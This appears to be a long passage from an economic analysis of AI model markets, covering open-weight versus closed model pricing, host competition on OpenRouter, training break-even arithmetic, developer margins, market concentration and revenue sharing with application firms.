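Becoming a host costs far less than training a model. Much of the serving software is free, and the main expense is chips. He et al. estimate that an eight-chip server able to run Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 costs about $15,000 a month.

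Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts on OpenRouter in November 2024, 39 in February 2025, 48 in April and 90 in December. These are running totals, so they include any host that has since left. Most of the newcomers served open-weight models. The number of closed-model developers stayed at ten from April 2025, while 75 developers had released open-weight models by December.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that 16 hosts sold DeepSeek-V3 in 2025, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Open weights do not guarantee competition, though. In late 2025, 137 open-weight models on OpenRouter had a single host and 32 had two. A host has to keep a model loaded on its chips whether or not requests arrive, so a model with few users may not support a second host.

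Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation between the number of hosts and the log of the price was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in log price. The correlation doesn't show that an extra host lowers the price, since cheap models attract users and popular models attract hosts.

### The discount at equal benchmark scores

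To compare open-weight and closed models of similar ability, Demirer and colleagues fitted this equation to 152 models on sale in December 2025:

log(input price) = α + β × Intelligence Index + δ × open + controls

The variable "open" is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one, so δ is the difference in log price between the two at the same score. The discount is 1 − eᵟ. If δ is −2, the open-weight model costs e⁻², or 13.5%, of the closed model's price, a discount of 86.5%, which the paper gives as 87%.

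| Controls besides the score | δ | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and context length | −2.46 | 91% |
| Also the model's age | −2.17 | 89% |
| Also the developer | −2.00 | 86% |
| Also a different effect of the score for older models | −1.91 | 85% |

The estimates are close to each other, but each has a wide margin of error. For δ = −2.00, the 95% interval is a discount of about 67% to 94%.

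Controlling for the developer matters because buyers might pay more for a familiar name. The estimate then depends only on firms that sell both open-weight and closed models, such as OpenAI, with its open-weight GPT-OSS, and Google, with Gemma. The discount barely shrinks, so the developer's brand cannot be the main reason for it. The regression uses only input prices, however, so it does not account for any extra tokens that a cheap model needs to reach the same score.

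Nagle and Yue found a similar gap in the prices buyers paid. In the summer of 2025, those prices averaged $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and 23 cents for open-weight models.

By the middle of 2026 the discount was much smaller in some parts of the market. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares models by the cost of running the whole Intelligence Index, a measure that accounts for token use. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but cost 35% less to run ($2,437 compared with $3,753). Among cheaper models, xAI's closed Grok 4.5 cost $640, less than the open-weight GLM-5.2 at $712. After price cuts, OpenAI's Luna also cost slightly less than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The 87% figure therefore applies to late 2025 and is probably too high for the models on sale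 a year later.

### The savings buyers passed up

Despite the discount, open-weight models rarely handled more than half of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025. Their share rose from 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% in December after programmers adopted xAI's closed Grok Code Fast 1. Nagle and Yue found that closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and 96% of spending between May and September. In one September week, buyers spent $4.2 million on the leading closed models and $142,000 on the leading open-weight ones.

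Nagle and Yue also found that open-weight models processed 63% to 88% fewer tokens than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores. This is only a correlation, since closed models may have advantages that prices and benchmark scores don't reflect.

They then estimated how much buyers could have saved. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open-weight model that beat each closed model on a benchmark and cost less. Where they found one, they assumed that all of the closed model's tokens moved to it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on the science exam GPQA and cost 18 cents per million input tokens, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and cost $2. Across four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among suitable replacements, spending would have fallen by between 57% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%. Average scores would have risen by 14%.

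To extend this to the whole market, Nagle and Yue multiplied the median by an estimate of all API spending in 2025:

$35.1 billion × 70.6% = $24.8 billion

The estimate of $35.1 billion looks too high. Nagle and Yue started from a Menlo Ventures figure of $8.6 billion, treated it as spending in the first half of 2025 and assumed exponential growth. Demirer and colleagues cite Menlo figures for API spending of $3.5 billion at the start of the year and $8.4 billion by the middle. A running total for the year would start at zero, so these are probably annual rates. If buyers spent about $8.4 billion in 2025, the same calculation gives savings of about $6 billion.

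Two other methods gave even larger estimates of the market, $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion. The larger estimate starts from OpenAI's API revenue, which Nagle and Yue put at 20% of its total annual revenue of $10 billion to $12 billion. At that market size, OpenAI would receive less than 4% of the world's API spending, which is hard to believe.

The 70.6% is probably too high as well. The simulation assumes a replacement model uses the same number of tokens, although some replacements, such as DeepSeek R1, generate long reasoning before they answer. It also counts every input token at full price, while users of coding agents pay much less for cached text. Buyers could have achieved some of the savings by switching to newer, cheaper closed models instead.

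The reverse calculation gives a much smaller number. Spending would have risen by only 1% to 3.5% if open-weight models had not existed and their users had bought the cheapest equally good closed model. This estimate leaves out any effect that open-weight models had on the prices of closed ones.

### Testing the explanations

Nagle and Yue list ten possible reasons why buyers stayed with closed models but could not distinguish between them with their data. Evidence from Azure and from 2026 helps narrow the list.

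Open-weight models still trail closed ones on long tasks. Carey reports in *Mozilla Report* that GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of models working as agents, while the best open-weight model scored 67.9%, so the open-weight model failed almost twice as often. If an attempt costs 10 cents on the open-weight model and 80 cents on the closed one, and a programmer has to step in after each failure, the closed model is cheaper overall when a failure takes more than about $4.50 of the programmer's time. A mistake in a casual translation costs far less, so the open-weight model is the cheaper choice for that work.

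This fits the pattern that Aubakirova and colleagues describe, in which closed models are used for high-value work and open-weight models for large volumes of cheaper work. The newsletter Interconnects likewise describes coding agents as the first large market in which buyers keep paying a substantial premium for better models.

**Buyers may want a supplier they can hold to account.** Taboga points out that banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier that documents how it handles data and accepts legal liability, which a file of weights cannot provide. A company that hosts the model can do both. Microsoft sold Llama and DeepSeek models on Azure alongside OpenAI's, but until mid-2025 only OpenAI's were widely used there. Having Microsoft as the supplier was evidently not enough to win customers for the open-weight models. This evidence is imperfect, because many firms may have come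 to Azure specifically for OpenAI's models.

Data rules affect some buyers. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. Using DeepSeek's own service risks sending data to China, but an American host can run the same weights without sending anything to DeepSeek. Nagle and Yue met organisations that did not know this distinction and feared that foreign agents could read requests to a Chinese model even if the organisations ran it on their own computers. The weights themselves could still contain flaws or biases, whoever hosts them.

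Firms have to test a replacement before they switch to it, but large savings can justify the effort. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Buyers' behaviour in 2026 suggests that these obstacles are not permanent. The table combines OpenRouter token counts from Demirer and colleagues for 2025, the investor Tunguz for June 2026 and Taboga for the last column.

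| Date | Open-weight models | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 25% | 64% |
| August 2025 | 45% | n/a |
| December 2025 | 25% | n/a |
| January 2026 | n/a | 62% |
| June 2026 | 69% | n/a |
| July 2026 | n/a | 23% |

Use of the four American developers' closed models on OpenRouter nearly tripled between January and July 2026, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, while use of all other models there grew about 16-fold. According to Tunguz, the lead among open-weight models passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, and later launches came from Xiaomi's MiMo, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Hy3. All of these are Chinese, so distrust of Chinese models can't have been a strong barrier for OpenRouter's customers. Large companies that buy directly from a developer may be more cautious.

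Open-weight models have a much smaller share of revenue than of tokens. At the average prices of summer 2025, a 69% share of tokens would bring in about 22% of spending. Mozilla reported in July 2026 that open-weight models had a third of use and 4% of revenue. But its analysis used an OpenRouter data set of 100 trillion tokens, apparently the one from 2025, so those figures probably predate the surge.

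### A leader and a competitive fringe

Even buyers who never use an open-weight model may pay less because one exists. Bergemann and colleagues show this by adding a competitive fringe, a group of hosts that sell an open-weight model at marginal cost, to their economic model of a single seller's menu. The original seller, now the leader, sells a closed model through prepaid budgets. Buyers can use both the open-weight and closed models, but only one for each task. The leader cannot see how much a buyer values better answers, which is indexed by θ.

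The leader's model costs more per unit but gains from fine-tuning, which improves it on every task at once. A larger budget makes fine-tuning more worthwhile, so the leader's advantage grows with the size of the budget. For a numerical example, suppose that:

- a fringe token costs 0.1 and a unit of the leader's budget costs the leader 0.2
- q units from the leader do as much work as q^1.5 fringe tokens
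- a buyer with N fringe tokens, or the equivalent, gets a value of θ√N
- θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1

Left with the fringe alone, a buyer keeps buying until one more token adds only 0.1 of value, which happens at N = (5θ)².

Low-value buyers use the fringe. Four units from the leader cost 0.8 to supply and replace eight fringe tokens, which also cost 0.8. Every buyer with θ below about 0.57 wants fewer than eight tokens, and can buy them from the fringe for less than the leader's own cost of supply.

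**Middle buyers get just enough from the leader to leave the fringe.** A buyer with θ = 0.6 would spend 0.90 on nine fringe tokens. The leader can do the same work with 4.33 units, which cost it 0.87, and sell them for 0.90. If it offered a smaller budget, the buyer would top it up with fringe tokens, and the leader would lose the sales on which its advantage is greatest. A larger budget would tempt buyers with a higher θ, and the leader would have to charge them less. Bergemann and colleagues call the amount that just ends the buyer's use of the fringe the limit quality:

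limit quality = (θσ / c_F)^(σ / ((1 − σ)(σ + γ_L)))

Here c_F is the fringe's cost, σ measures how quickly returns to extra tokens diminish, and γ_L measures the leader's returns to fine-tuning. The example uses σ = 0.5 and γ_L = 0.25.

**High-value buyers get the same quantity a single seller would give them, at a lower price.** Above a θ of about 0.70, that quantity is already larger than the limit quality, so the leader has no reason to change it. The price falls because buyers now have a better alternative.

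| Buyer's θ | Single seller: units | Payment | Buyer's gain | With a fringe: leader's units | Payment to leader | Fringe tokens | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 4.33 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 25.6 | 8.26 | 0.85 | 25.6 | 7.20 | 0 | 1.91 |

The fringe raises the middle buyer's budget more than 13-fold. The buyer at 0.8 pays 1.06 less, even though it never uses an open-weight token. He et al. describe a similar effect in China, where, according to industry reports, DeepSeek has anchored API prices since early 2025, even for buyers who never moved to it.

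The result assumes that the fringe sells at marginal cost and gains nothing from fine-tuning, and that returns to extra tokens diminish at the same rate for both models. It also assumes that the distribution of θ satisfies the standard monotone hazard rate condition, under which (1 − F)/f never rises with θ. Even then, some of the three groups may be empty, depending on the costs.

The condition on fine-tuning is the hardest to accept, since firms often choose open weights because they can train the model further on their own data. The leader's advantage could instead come from something that helps with every task, such as good tools and reliable service, but the slides do not include a model of this. The theory also predicts that no buyer will use both models, but some programmers plan with an expensive model and carry out the work with a cheap one. Finally, if the hosts in the real fringe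 all sold at the same marginal cost, they would charge the same price, and they do not.

### Why identical weights sell at different prices

Demirer and colleagues measured the spread of prices for the same model with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was usually close to zero for closed models but reached 1.7 in some cases for open-weight models. If nine hosts charge 20 cents and a tenth charges $2.80, the coefficient is about 1.7, so the highest values probably come from one or two very expensive hosts rather than from wide differences among most hosts. The measure also gives every host equal weight, however few customers it has.

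Speed explains part of the spread in prices, since hosts that generated tokens faster charged significantly more. About 14% of observations came from hosts more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model. Delay before the first token varied just as widely but had no significant relationship with price. Context length could not explain much of the spread, because 44% of hosts offered the same limit.

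Some hosts may also sell a quantised version of the model, which is cheaper to serve. Demirer and colleagues mention this possibility but do not measure it. Gao and colleagues' audit of Llama endpoints suggests that in 2024 hosted versions differed from the original model often enough to matter.

Costs per token differ even between hosts with identical chips and software, because a host pays for a server whether or not it is busy. If a server rents for $15,000 a month, each million tokens costs 25 cents when the server processes 60 billion tokens a month and $1 when it processes 15 billion. A new host with few customers may be unable to match an established one's price without losing money.

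Buyers who don't compare prices help expensive hosts survive. If everyone chose the cheapest of several identical hosts, a host that charged 10% more would lose nearly all its sales. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of −1.11 implies that it would lose only about a tenth. Nobody has measured how much of this weak response to price comes from inattention and how much from real differences between hosts, such as reliability or where they store data.

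OpenRouter's routing software reduces buyers' need to watch prices, since a buyer who never looks at a price list still gets a fairly cheap mix of hosts. It also sends some traffic to hosts that are not the cheapest.

### Sending work to the cheapest adequate host

Competition among hosts lowers prices only if buyers can tell which hosts do a task well and how much each host spends to serve it. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a platform for finding out both. In its example, one provider charges 6 cents per token and has costs of 1 cent, while a rival charges 7 cents and has costs of 4 cents. If their answers are equally good, the buyer pays 6 cents at these prices, but competition for the task would lower the price to 4 cents, below which the rival would lose money.

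Their platform reaches that price with a reverse second-price auction:

1. The buyer sets a minimum average quality, such as 80% of answers correct.
2. Before each request, every provider bids its estimate of the average cost of serving one.
3. The platform drops any provider whose record shows that it falls short of the minimum. It makes a generous allowance for chance at first and a smaller one as evidence accumulates.
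4. The lowest remaining bidder serves the request and receives roughly the next-lowest bid, with an adjustment for how much the platform knows about each provider.
5. From time to time the platform sends a request to a less-tested provider at a high fixed payment, to learn more about it.

It makes sense for a provider to bid its true cost because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. It gains nothing by bidding higher, which could lose it profitable work, or lower, which could win it work at a loss. Rontogiannis and colleagues prove that, over many requests, almost all the work goes to the cheapest adequate provider and the average payment approaches the second-lowest cost.

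This payment can be higher than the list price. The researchers simulated 70,000 requests with small Llama and Qwen models and assumed that each provider's cost was its list price divided by 1.25. On GPQA, the two adequate providers had similar costs, and by the end buyers paid 12% less than the list price, excluding the requests the platform used for learning. On school mathematics problems, the nearest adequate rival was much more expensive, and buyers paid 37% more than the list price. Buyers facing a provider with a large cost advantage would therefore do better to keep the option of buying at its list price.

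The platform also needs thousands of similar requests and a reliable way to grade the answers. In the GPQA test, it needed about 11,000 requests to rule out one model that fell just short of the minimum. Buyers pay for this learning, and providers could collude on their bids. The method is much better suited to a company that runs the same kind of coding job all day and has automatic tests than to one that wants occasional help with contracts.

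A reseller can profit from the same price differences without an auction. In the programming example above, the open-weight model costs 10 cents per attempt and the closed one 80 cents. A reseller could try the open-weight model first, run automatic tests and send only the failures to the closed model. With a failure rate of 32%, the average cost is about 36 cents per task, and the reseller solves at least as many tasks as the closed model would alone. It could undercut the closed model by charging 60 cents and keep about 24 cents per task. If several resellers did this, competition would push the price down towards 36 cents, and the closed model's developer would be left with only the third or so of tasks that the open-weight model fails.

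### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 show that open weights do not always mean a low price. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 and charged about 4% of the price of OpenAI's o1-preview for both input and output. Taboga notes that because anyone could host R1, the cost of renting chips limited its price, whatever DeepSeek charged.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, closer to the prices of American models. It promised to release the weights later, so at launch no rival host could undercut it. Even with the weights, few firms could compete, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's R1. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights alone would need 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while R1's would need nine.

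K3 was also slow, generating about 33 tokens per second, less than half the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol. It used about 130 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index, roughly twice the median. Within days, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company paused new subscriptions. A developer with a popular model and too few chips has little reason to cut its price. It may even gain when other hosts serve the customers it has to turn away.

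Investors reacted differently to the two releases. Between 24 and 27 January 2025, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 17%, apparently because investors thought cheap models would need fewer chips. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, Nvidia fell 4.6%, while Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that compete directly with Moonshot, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also release open-weight models but have large cloud and consumer businesses, lost less than 2%.

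Taboga concludes that a strong open-weight model mainly threatens firms that sell little except models, and moves profit towards those that own computing capacity and customer relationships. The price movements are consistent with this conclusion but are weak evidence for it, because companies also reported earnings during both periods. The July 2026 period also included a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

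Developers give up much of the revenue from their models when they publish the weights, and it's not obvious why they continue to do so. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) examined models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, and estimated that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers must therefore expect most of the return to come later.

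## Training costs, concentration and the firms that build on models

A developer that sells tokens at marginal cost earns nothing towards the fixed cost of training, whether or not it publishes its weights. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training a model on the scale of GPT-4. Developers can recover that much only by selling a very large number of tokens above marginal cost.

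### How many tokens pay for a training run

The number of tokens a developer must sell to recover its training cost is:

tokens to break even = training cost ÷ (price − serving cost)

Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving costs $1 per million tokens.

| Price per million tokens | Markup | Tokens to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $3.00 | 333 trillion |
| $2.00 | $1.00 | 1,000 trillion |
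| $1.25 | $0.25 | 4,000 trillion |
| $1.00 | $0 | never |

Halving the price from $4 to $2 triples the volume a provider must sell to break even. The same cut would raise sales only about 2.1-fold at a price elasticity of −1.1, the strongest response that researchers have estimated from OpenRouter data for a single seller.

The developer also has limited time to sell those tokens. If it sells a steady 60 trillion a month at $4 per million, it earns $180 million a month after serving costs and recovers the $1 billion in under six months. If sales instead start at that level and fall by a fifth every month, they will total at most 300 trillion tokens, too few to break even. On Zhang and colleagues' figures, the typical frontier version's share of OpenRouter revenue falls slightly faster than that, though growth of the whole market has offset much of the loss. Recovering the cost of a model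 trained today therefore depends on market growth as well as the model's quality.

### How much training is worth buying

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, ask how large a model a profit-maximising firm would train if it had no rivals. They start from an inverse demand function, which gives the price at which the firm can sell a given number of tokens:

price = ω f(q) − δt

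Here q is the model's quality, t is the number of tokens sold, and δ is how far the price must fall to sell one more. The term ω f(q) is the price ceiling, the most that anyone would pay for a token. It rises with quality because each buyer has a minimum quality below which the model is useless, so a better model becomes useful to more people. The function f can take several shapes:

f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ, or ln(q) when γ = 0

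When γ is higher, improvements in quality add less and less to the ceiling. At γ = −1, the lowest value Hao and Merrill consider, equal gains in quality raise the ceiling by equal amounts.

Quality depends on the number of parameters, n, and the number of training tokens, d:

q = min(a n^α, b d^β)

The minimum means that extra parameters don't raise quality without extra data, and vice versa. Estimates of α and β are around 0.3, so doubling both n and d raises quality by only about 23%. Training takes about 6nd operations and serving takes 2n per token, so the same doubling quadruples the cost of training and doubles the cost of serving a token.

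The most profitable price is halfway between the price ceiling and the cost of serving a token:

price = ½ (ω f(q) + 2n/E)

E is the number of operations a dollar buys. Training cost does not appear in the formula because the firm has already spent that money when it sets the price. The firm charges whatever earns the most from the model it has, so training cost affects the price only by influencing which model the firm trains.

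Suppose a standard model has a price ceiling of $9 per million tokens and costs $1 per million tokens to serve and $0.4 billion to train. Each doubling of n and d adds $2.08 to the ceiling, and selling another trillion tokens requires cutting the price by one cent per million.

| Size and data | Price ceiling | Serving cost | Price | Tokens sold | Profit before training | Training cost | Final profit |
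|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $6.92 | $0.50 | $3.71 | 321 trillion | $1.03 billion | $0.10 billion | $0.93 billion |
| Standard | $9.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 | 400 trillion | $1.60 billion | $0.40 billion | $1.20 billion |
| Double | $11.08 | $2.00 | $6.54 | 454 trillion | $2.06 billion | $1.60 billion | $0.46 billion |

The largest model sells the most tokens at the highest price, but the standard one is the most profitable.

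If chips become twice as efficient, halving the cost of both training and serving, the best model becomes about 62% larger and the firm spends a third more on training it, about $0.53 billion. The price rises from $5.00 to $5.63, although the serving cost falls to 81 cents. More efficient chips can therefore raise the price of a developer's best model, which may help explain why Du found almost no downward trend in flagship prices. If the firm runs out of training data, however, a larger model would be no better, and more efficient chips would only reduce the training bill.

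Hao and Merrill compare their theory with growth rates from Epoch AI. Each year, training compute grows fivefold, a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations, and better methods make training about three times as efficient. If γ is zero, their theory implies that profitable training spending can grow at most about 4.1-fold a year. They conclude that training is growing too fast to be profitable unless γ is about −0.77 or lower, which would mean that buyers' willingness to pay barely diminishes as quality rises.

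That conclusion looks too strong, because the fivefold figure measures computing and the limit applies to spending. If a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing each year as the year before, fivefold growth in computing requires spending to grow only about 3.6-fold, which is within the limit. But the theory also leaves out rivals. A competitor with a similar model would keep the price below the ceiling, so the firm would earn less from the same training run.

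### What developers earn on each token

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Developers seldom publish it, but DeepSeek released figures for one day in late February 2025. That day, it used an average of about 1,800 Nvidia chips to process 608 billion input tokens and generate 168 billion output tokens. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the chips cost $87,072. If DeepSeek had charged its R1 prices for every token, its revenue would have been $562,027 and its gross margin about 85%.

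DeepSeek counted only chip rental as a cost and left out training, research and staff. It said its actual revenue was much lower because its V3 model was cheaper than R1, it offered night-time discounts and its chat app was free. Revenue would have covered the chip rental if customers had paid the average R1 price for about 16% of the tokens. The figures show that an efficient model can cost far less to serve than its list price, but they don't show that DeepSeek made a profit.

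The best evidence on American developers' margins is indirect. The margins of about 75% that SemiAnalysis and Zhang and colleagues use are inputs to their calculations, not findings. OpenAI's July 2026 cut in Luna's input price, from $1 to 20 cents, provides a rough check. If the new price covers the serving cost after a 30% saving, the serving cost at launch was at most 29 cents, which implies a margin of at least 71% on the original price. The true margin could have been lower if OpenAI made larger savings than it described or now sells Luna at a loss.

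Two years earlier, by contrast, Korinek and Vipra (2024) reported in *Concentrating Intelligence* that many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs. They relied on press and analyst commentary, and warned that below-cost pricing is hard to identify in a young industry with high fixed costs. Margins may have risen since then as serving became cheaper, or the observers may have been wrong.

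An API margin is also a poor guide to a whole company's profitability. Suppose a developer earns 90% of its revenue from API sales at a 75% margin and 10% from subscriptions, which use 40% of its serving computers, in line with Megalaa and colleagues' estimates for Anthropic. For every $100 of revenue, serving API customers then costs $22.50 and serving subscribers costs $15, so the overall gross margin is 62.5% and subscriptions lose money. The developer must also pay for staff, free users and the training of its next model, so it could still lose money every year.

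### Concentration on OpenRouter

If only a few developers can recover their training costs, they should end up with most of the sales. The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and four equal firms score 2,500.

Demirer and colleagues calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each type of use on OpenRouter in 2025, based on developers' shares of tokens. Many types, including programming, health and marketing, scored between 3,000 and 5,000, about the same as a market with two or three equal firms. Translation scored nearly 8,000, as it would if one developer had 89% of tokens and another had 11%. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

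The index for OpenRouter as a whole was much lower, because different developers led in different uses. Suppose two uses are equally large, and one developer has 90% of the first and 10% of the second while its rival has the reverse. The index is 8,200 for each use but 5,000 for the two combined. In 2025 the largest developer on OpenRouter usually had 25% to 50% of tokens and the second-largest 15% to 30%. Developers ranked sixth to tenth together had 5% to 15%.

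Demirer and colleagues found similar concentration scores whether they counted each model or each developer separately. This suggests that most developers had only one popular model for each use, because combining a developer's popular models would raise the score. For example, if one developer had two models with 40% shares and a rival had one with 20%, the score would be 3,600 by model and 6,800 by developer. Demirer and colleagues instead conclude that when buyers use several models for one purpose, the models often come from the same developer.

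Demirer and colleagues do not claim that these types of use are markets in the antitrust sense. Competition authorities usually define a market by asking whether a single firm that controlled every product in it could profitably raise the price by, say, 5%. A firm that controlled all the models now used for translation on OpenRouter probably could not, because its customers could translate with a model that others use for marketing, or buy directly from a developer.

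High concentration also doesn't prove market power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the supply chain for AI, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that a few firms may have large shares because they are more efficient. Translation supports this caution, since it was the most concentrated use but also one of the cheapest. To show market power, a competition authority would need evidence that buyers had no alternatives.

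The 2025 scores are also out of date, because the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled only 23% of OpenRouter's tokens by July 2026. That share would add only 529 points to the index even if one company held all of it. Chinese developers have taken much of the rest, but nobody has published a new index that includes them.

### Will the market settle on a few developers?

High fixed costs favour large sellers. In the break-even example, training costs $1 billion and serving costs $1 per million tokens. Suppose buyers want 1,000 trillion tokens in total and equally good developers split the sales evenly.

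| Number of developers | Tokens sold by each | Training cost per million tokens | Total cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 trillion | $1 | $2 |
| 2 | 500 trillion | $2 | $3 |
| 4 | 250 trillion | $4 | $5 |
| 10 | 100 trillion | $10 | $11 |

If competition holds the price at $4, the market can support two developers but not four. If demand grows fourfold, it can support ten. The number of developers that can survive therefore depends on whether demand grows faster than the cost of training a competitive model.

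Korinek and Vipra expect economies of scale and economies of scope, the savings from using one model for many purposes, to push the market towards concentration. Economic Policy, the journal that published their work, warned in *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier draft, that the market may become extremely concentrated because of the cost of computing and data.

Korinek and Vipra also describe evidence against this prediction. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was clearly ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. The top four developers were so close that users would prefer OpenAI's best model to fourth-placed Anthropic's only about 58% of the time. Third-placed xAI released its model 17 months after the company was founded. Korinek and Vipra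 take its rise as a sign that the market is contestable for anyone willing to spend enough.

A market is contestable if the threat of entry keeps prices low even when there are few sellers. This works best when an entrant can leave without losing its investment, but a developer can't recover its training costs. Incumbents could also cut their prices once a new rival has paid for its model. xAI's fast entry is therefore good evidence that a rich newcomer can build a strong model, but weaker evidence that the threat of entry keeps prices low. Demirer and colleagues found no growth in the number of closed-model developers after April 2025, and they suggest that new entrants face diminishing returns.

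The leading model has changed often since then, but this fits either view, because the lead can change every few months among the same few companies. The surge of Chinese open-weight models in 2026 is stronger evidence against a closed group of leaders, although their developers earn much less per token.

### Sharing revenue with firms that build on models

Many businesses sell products, such as legal assistants and coding tools, that use another company's model. A legal software firm, for instance, might fine-tune a general model on its own documents. The firm and the model's provider then both contribute to the quality of the product.

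*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models the relationship between a model developer and a firm that builds an application on the model as a three-step game. The two first agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then pays to bring the model to a general level of performance, and the application firm pays to improve it for its own customers. Revenue rises in proportion to final performance. Each side's cost rises faster than the improvement it makes, and each invests according to the share of revenue it will receive.

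In the table's example, any given improvement costs the developer twice as much as it costs the application firm. Costs rise with the square of the improvement, and the scale is chosen to give round numbers.

| Developer's share | Revenue | Developer's profit | Application firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $45.0 million | $22.5 million | $0 |
| 67% | $60.0 million | $30.0 million | $15.0 million |
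| 50% | $67.5 million | $28.1 million | $22.5 million |
| 33% | $75.0 million | $22.5 million | $30.0 million |

A developer that could dictate the terms would take 67% of the revenue rather than all of it, because the application firm invests nothing if it gets no revenue. A share above 67% leaves both companies worse off. Below 67%, changing the split helps one company and hurts the other, and the outcome depends on bargaining. If the developer could improve the product more cheaply than the application firm, its best share would be 100%. Laufer and colleagues compare the arrangement with Apple's App Store, where Apple shares revenue with the outside firms that make its phones more useful.

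Laufer and colleagues sort the firms that build on a model serving many industries into three types: contributors, which improve the model before selling it; free-riders, which sell it as it is; and abstainers, which stay out. Suppose a firm keeps 30% of its revenue and could sell $10 million of services with the unimproved model. Its $3 million share would cover $2 million of fixed costs, such as legal approvals, so it should enter. If $1 million of fine-tuning would add $5 million in sales, the firm would receive $1.5 million of that and should invest. If fine-tuning would add only $2 million in sales, the firm would receive $0.6 million and should sell the model as it is. If its fixed costs were $6 million, it should stay out in either case.

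Most application firms pay for tokens and do not share revenue. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that per-token fees reduce how much application firms produce, while lump-sum access fees do not. A revenue share can also avoid the reduction caused by a markup on tokens.

For example, suppose an application firm can sell q million subscriptions at a price of 10 − q dollars, and the developer spends $2 supplying the tokens for each subscription. If the developer charges the firm $6 per subscription for those tokens, the firm sells 2 million subscriptions at $8. The developer earns $8 million and the firm earns $4 million. If the developer instead supplies tokens at cost, the firm sells 4 million subscriptions at $6 and earns $16 million. The developer could take $10 million of that as a fixed fee. Both companies would then earn more than before, and customers would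 pay less.

Economists call the problem with the per-token markup double marginalisation, because each company adds a markup to the same product. The solution resembles Bergemann and colleagues' prepaid budgets, but the developer needs to know roughly how much the application is worth to set the fee.

Competition between application firms also weakens their bargaining position. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates separately with each firm. A travel agency that refuses a deal must compete with rivals that have already cut their costs by using the language model, so it is worse off than it would be if no firm had access.

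### When application firms compete harder on price

Economists usually expect a supplier to gain when the firms it supplies compete harder on price, because smaller markups lead customers to buy more and the supplier then sells more. Qian and colleagues show that the supplier may not gain when the firms also pay to fine-tune its model.

In their model, one developer serves two application firms and sets two prices, one for fine-tuning and one for each use of the finished model. The firms choose how much data to use for fine-tuning, and then set their own prices. Demand for firm i is:

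dᵢ = 1 − pᵢ − θ_p(pᵢ − pⱼ) + qᵢ + θ_q(qᵢ − qⱼ)

The product's price is p, and its quality is q, which rises with the amount of data used for fine-tuning. Customers move more readily to the cheaper product when θ_p is higher and to the higher-quality one when θ_q is higher.

When θ_p rises, the firms cut their prices, which increases sales. But with a smaller markup, each firm gains less from attracting customers through better quality, so it buys less fine-tuning. The developer then loses fine-tuning revenue, and the worse product attracts fewer customers. Qian and colleagues prove that the developer's profit falls if θ_q is above a threshold and rises otherwise.

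An example calculated from the paper's formulas sets θ_q at 0.2, the developer's computing cost coefficient at 0.1 and the firms' data preparation cost coefficient at 0.45.

| | No price rivalry (θ_p = 0) | Some price rivalry (θ_p = 0.4) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of each firm's product | 1.06 | 0.96 | −10% |
| Data each firm uses for fine-tuning | 0.70 | 0.54 | −22% |
| Developer's price for fine-tuning | 0.133 | 0.012 | −91% |
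| Developer's price per use | 0.43 | 0.54 | +25% |
| Developer's profit | 0.63 | 0.58 | −8% |
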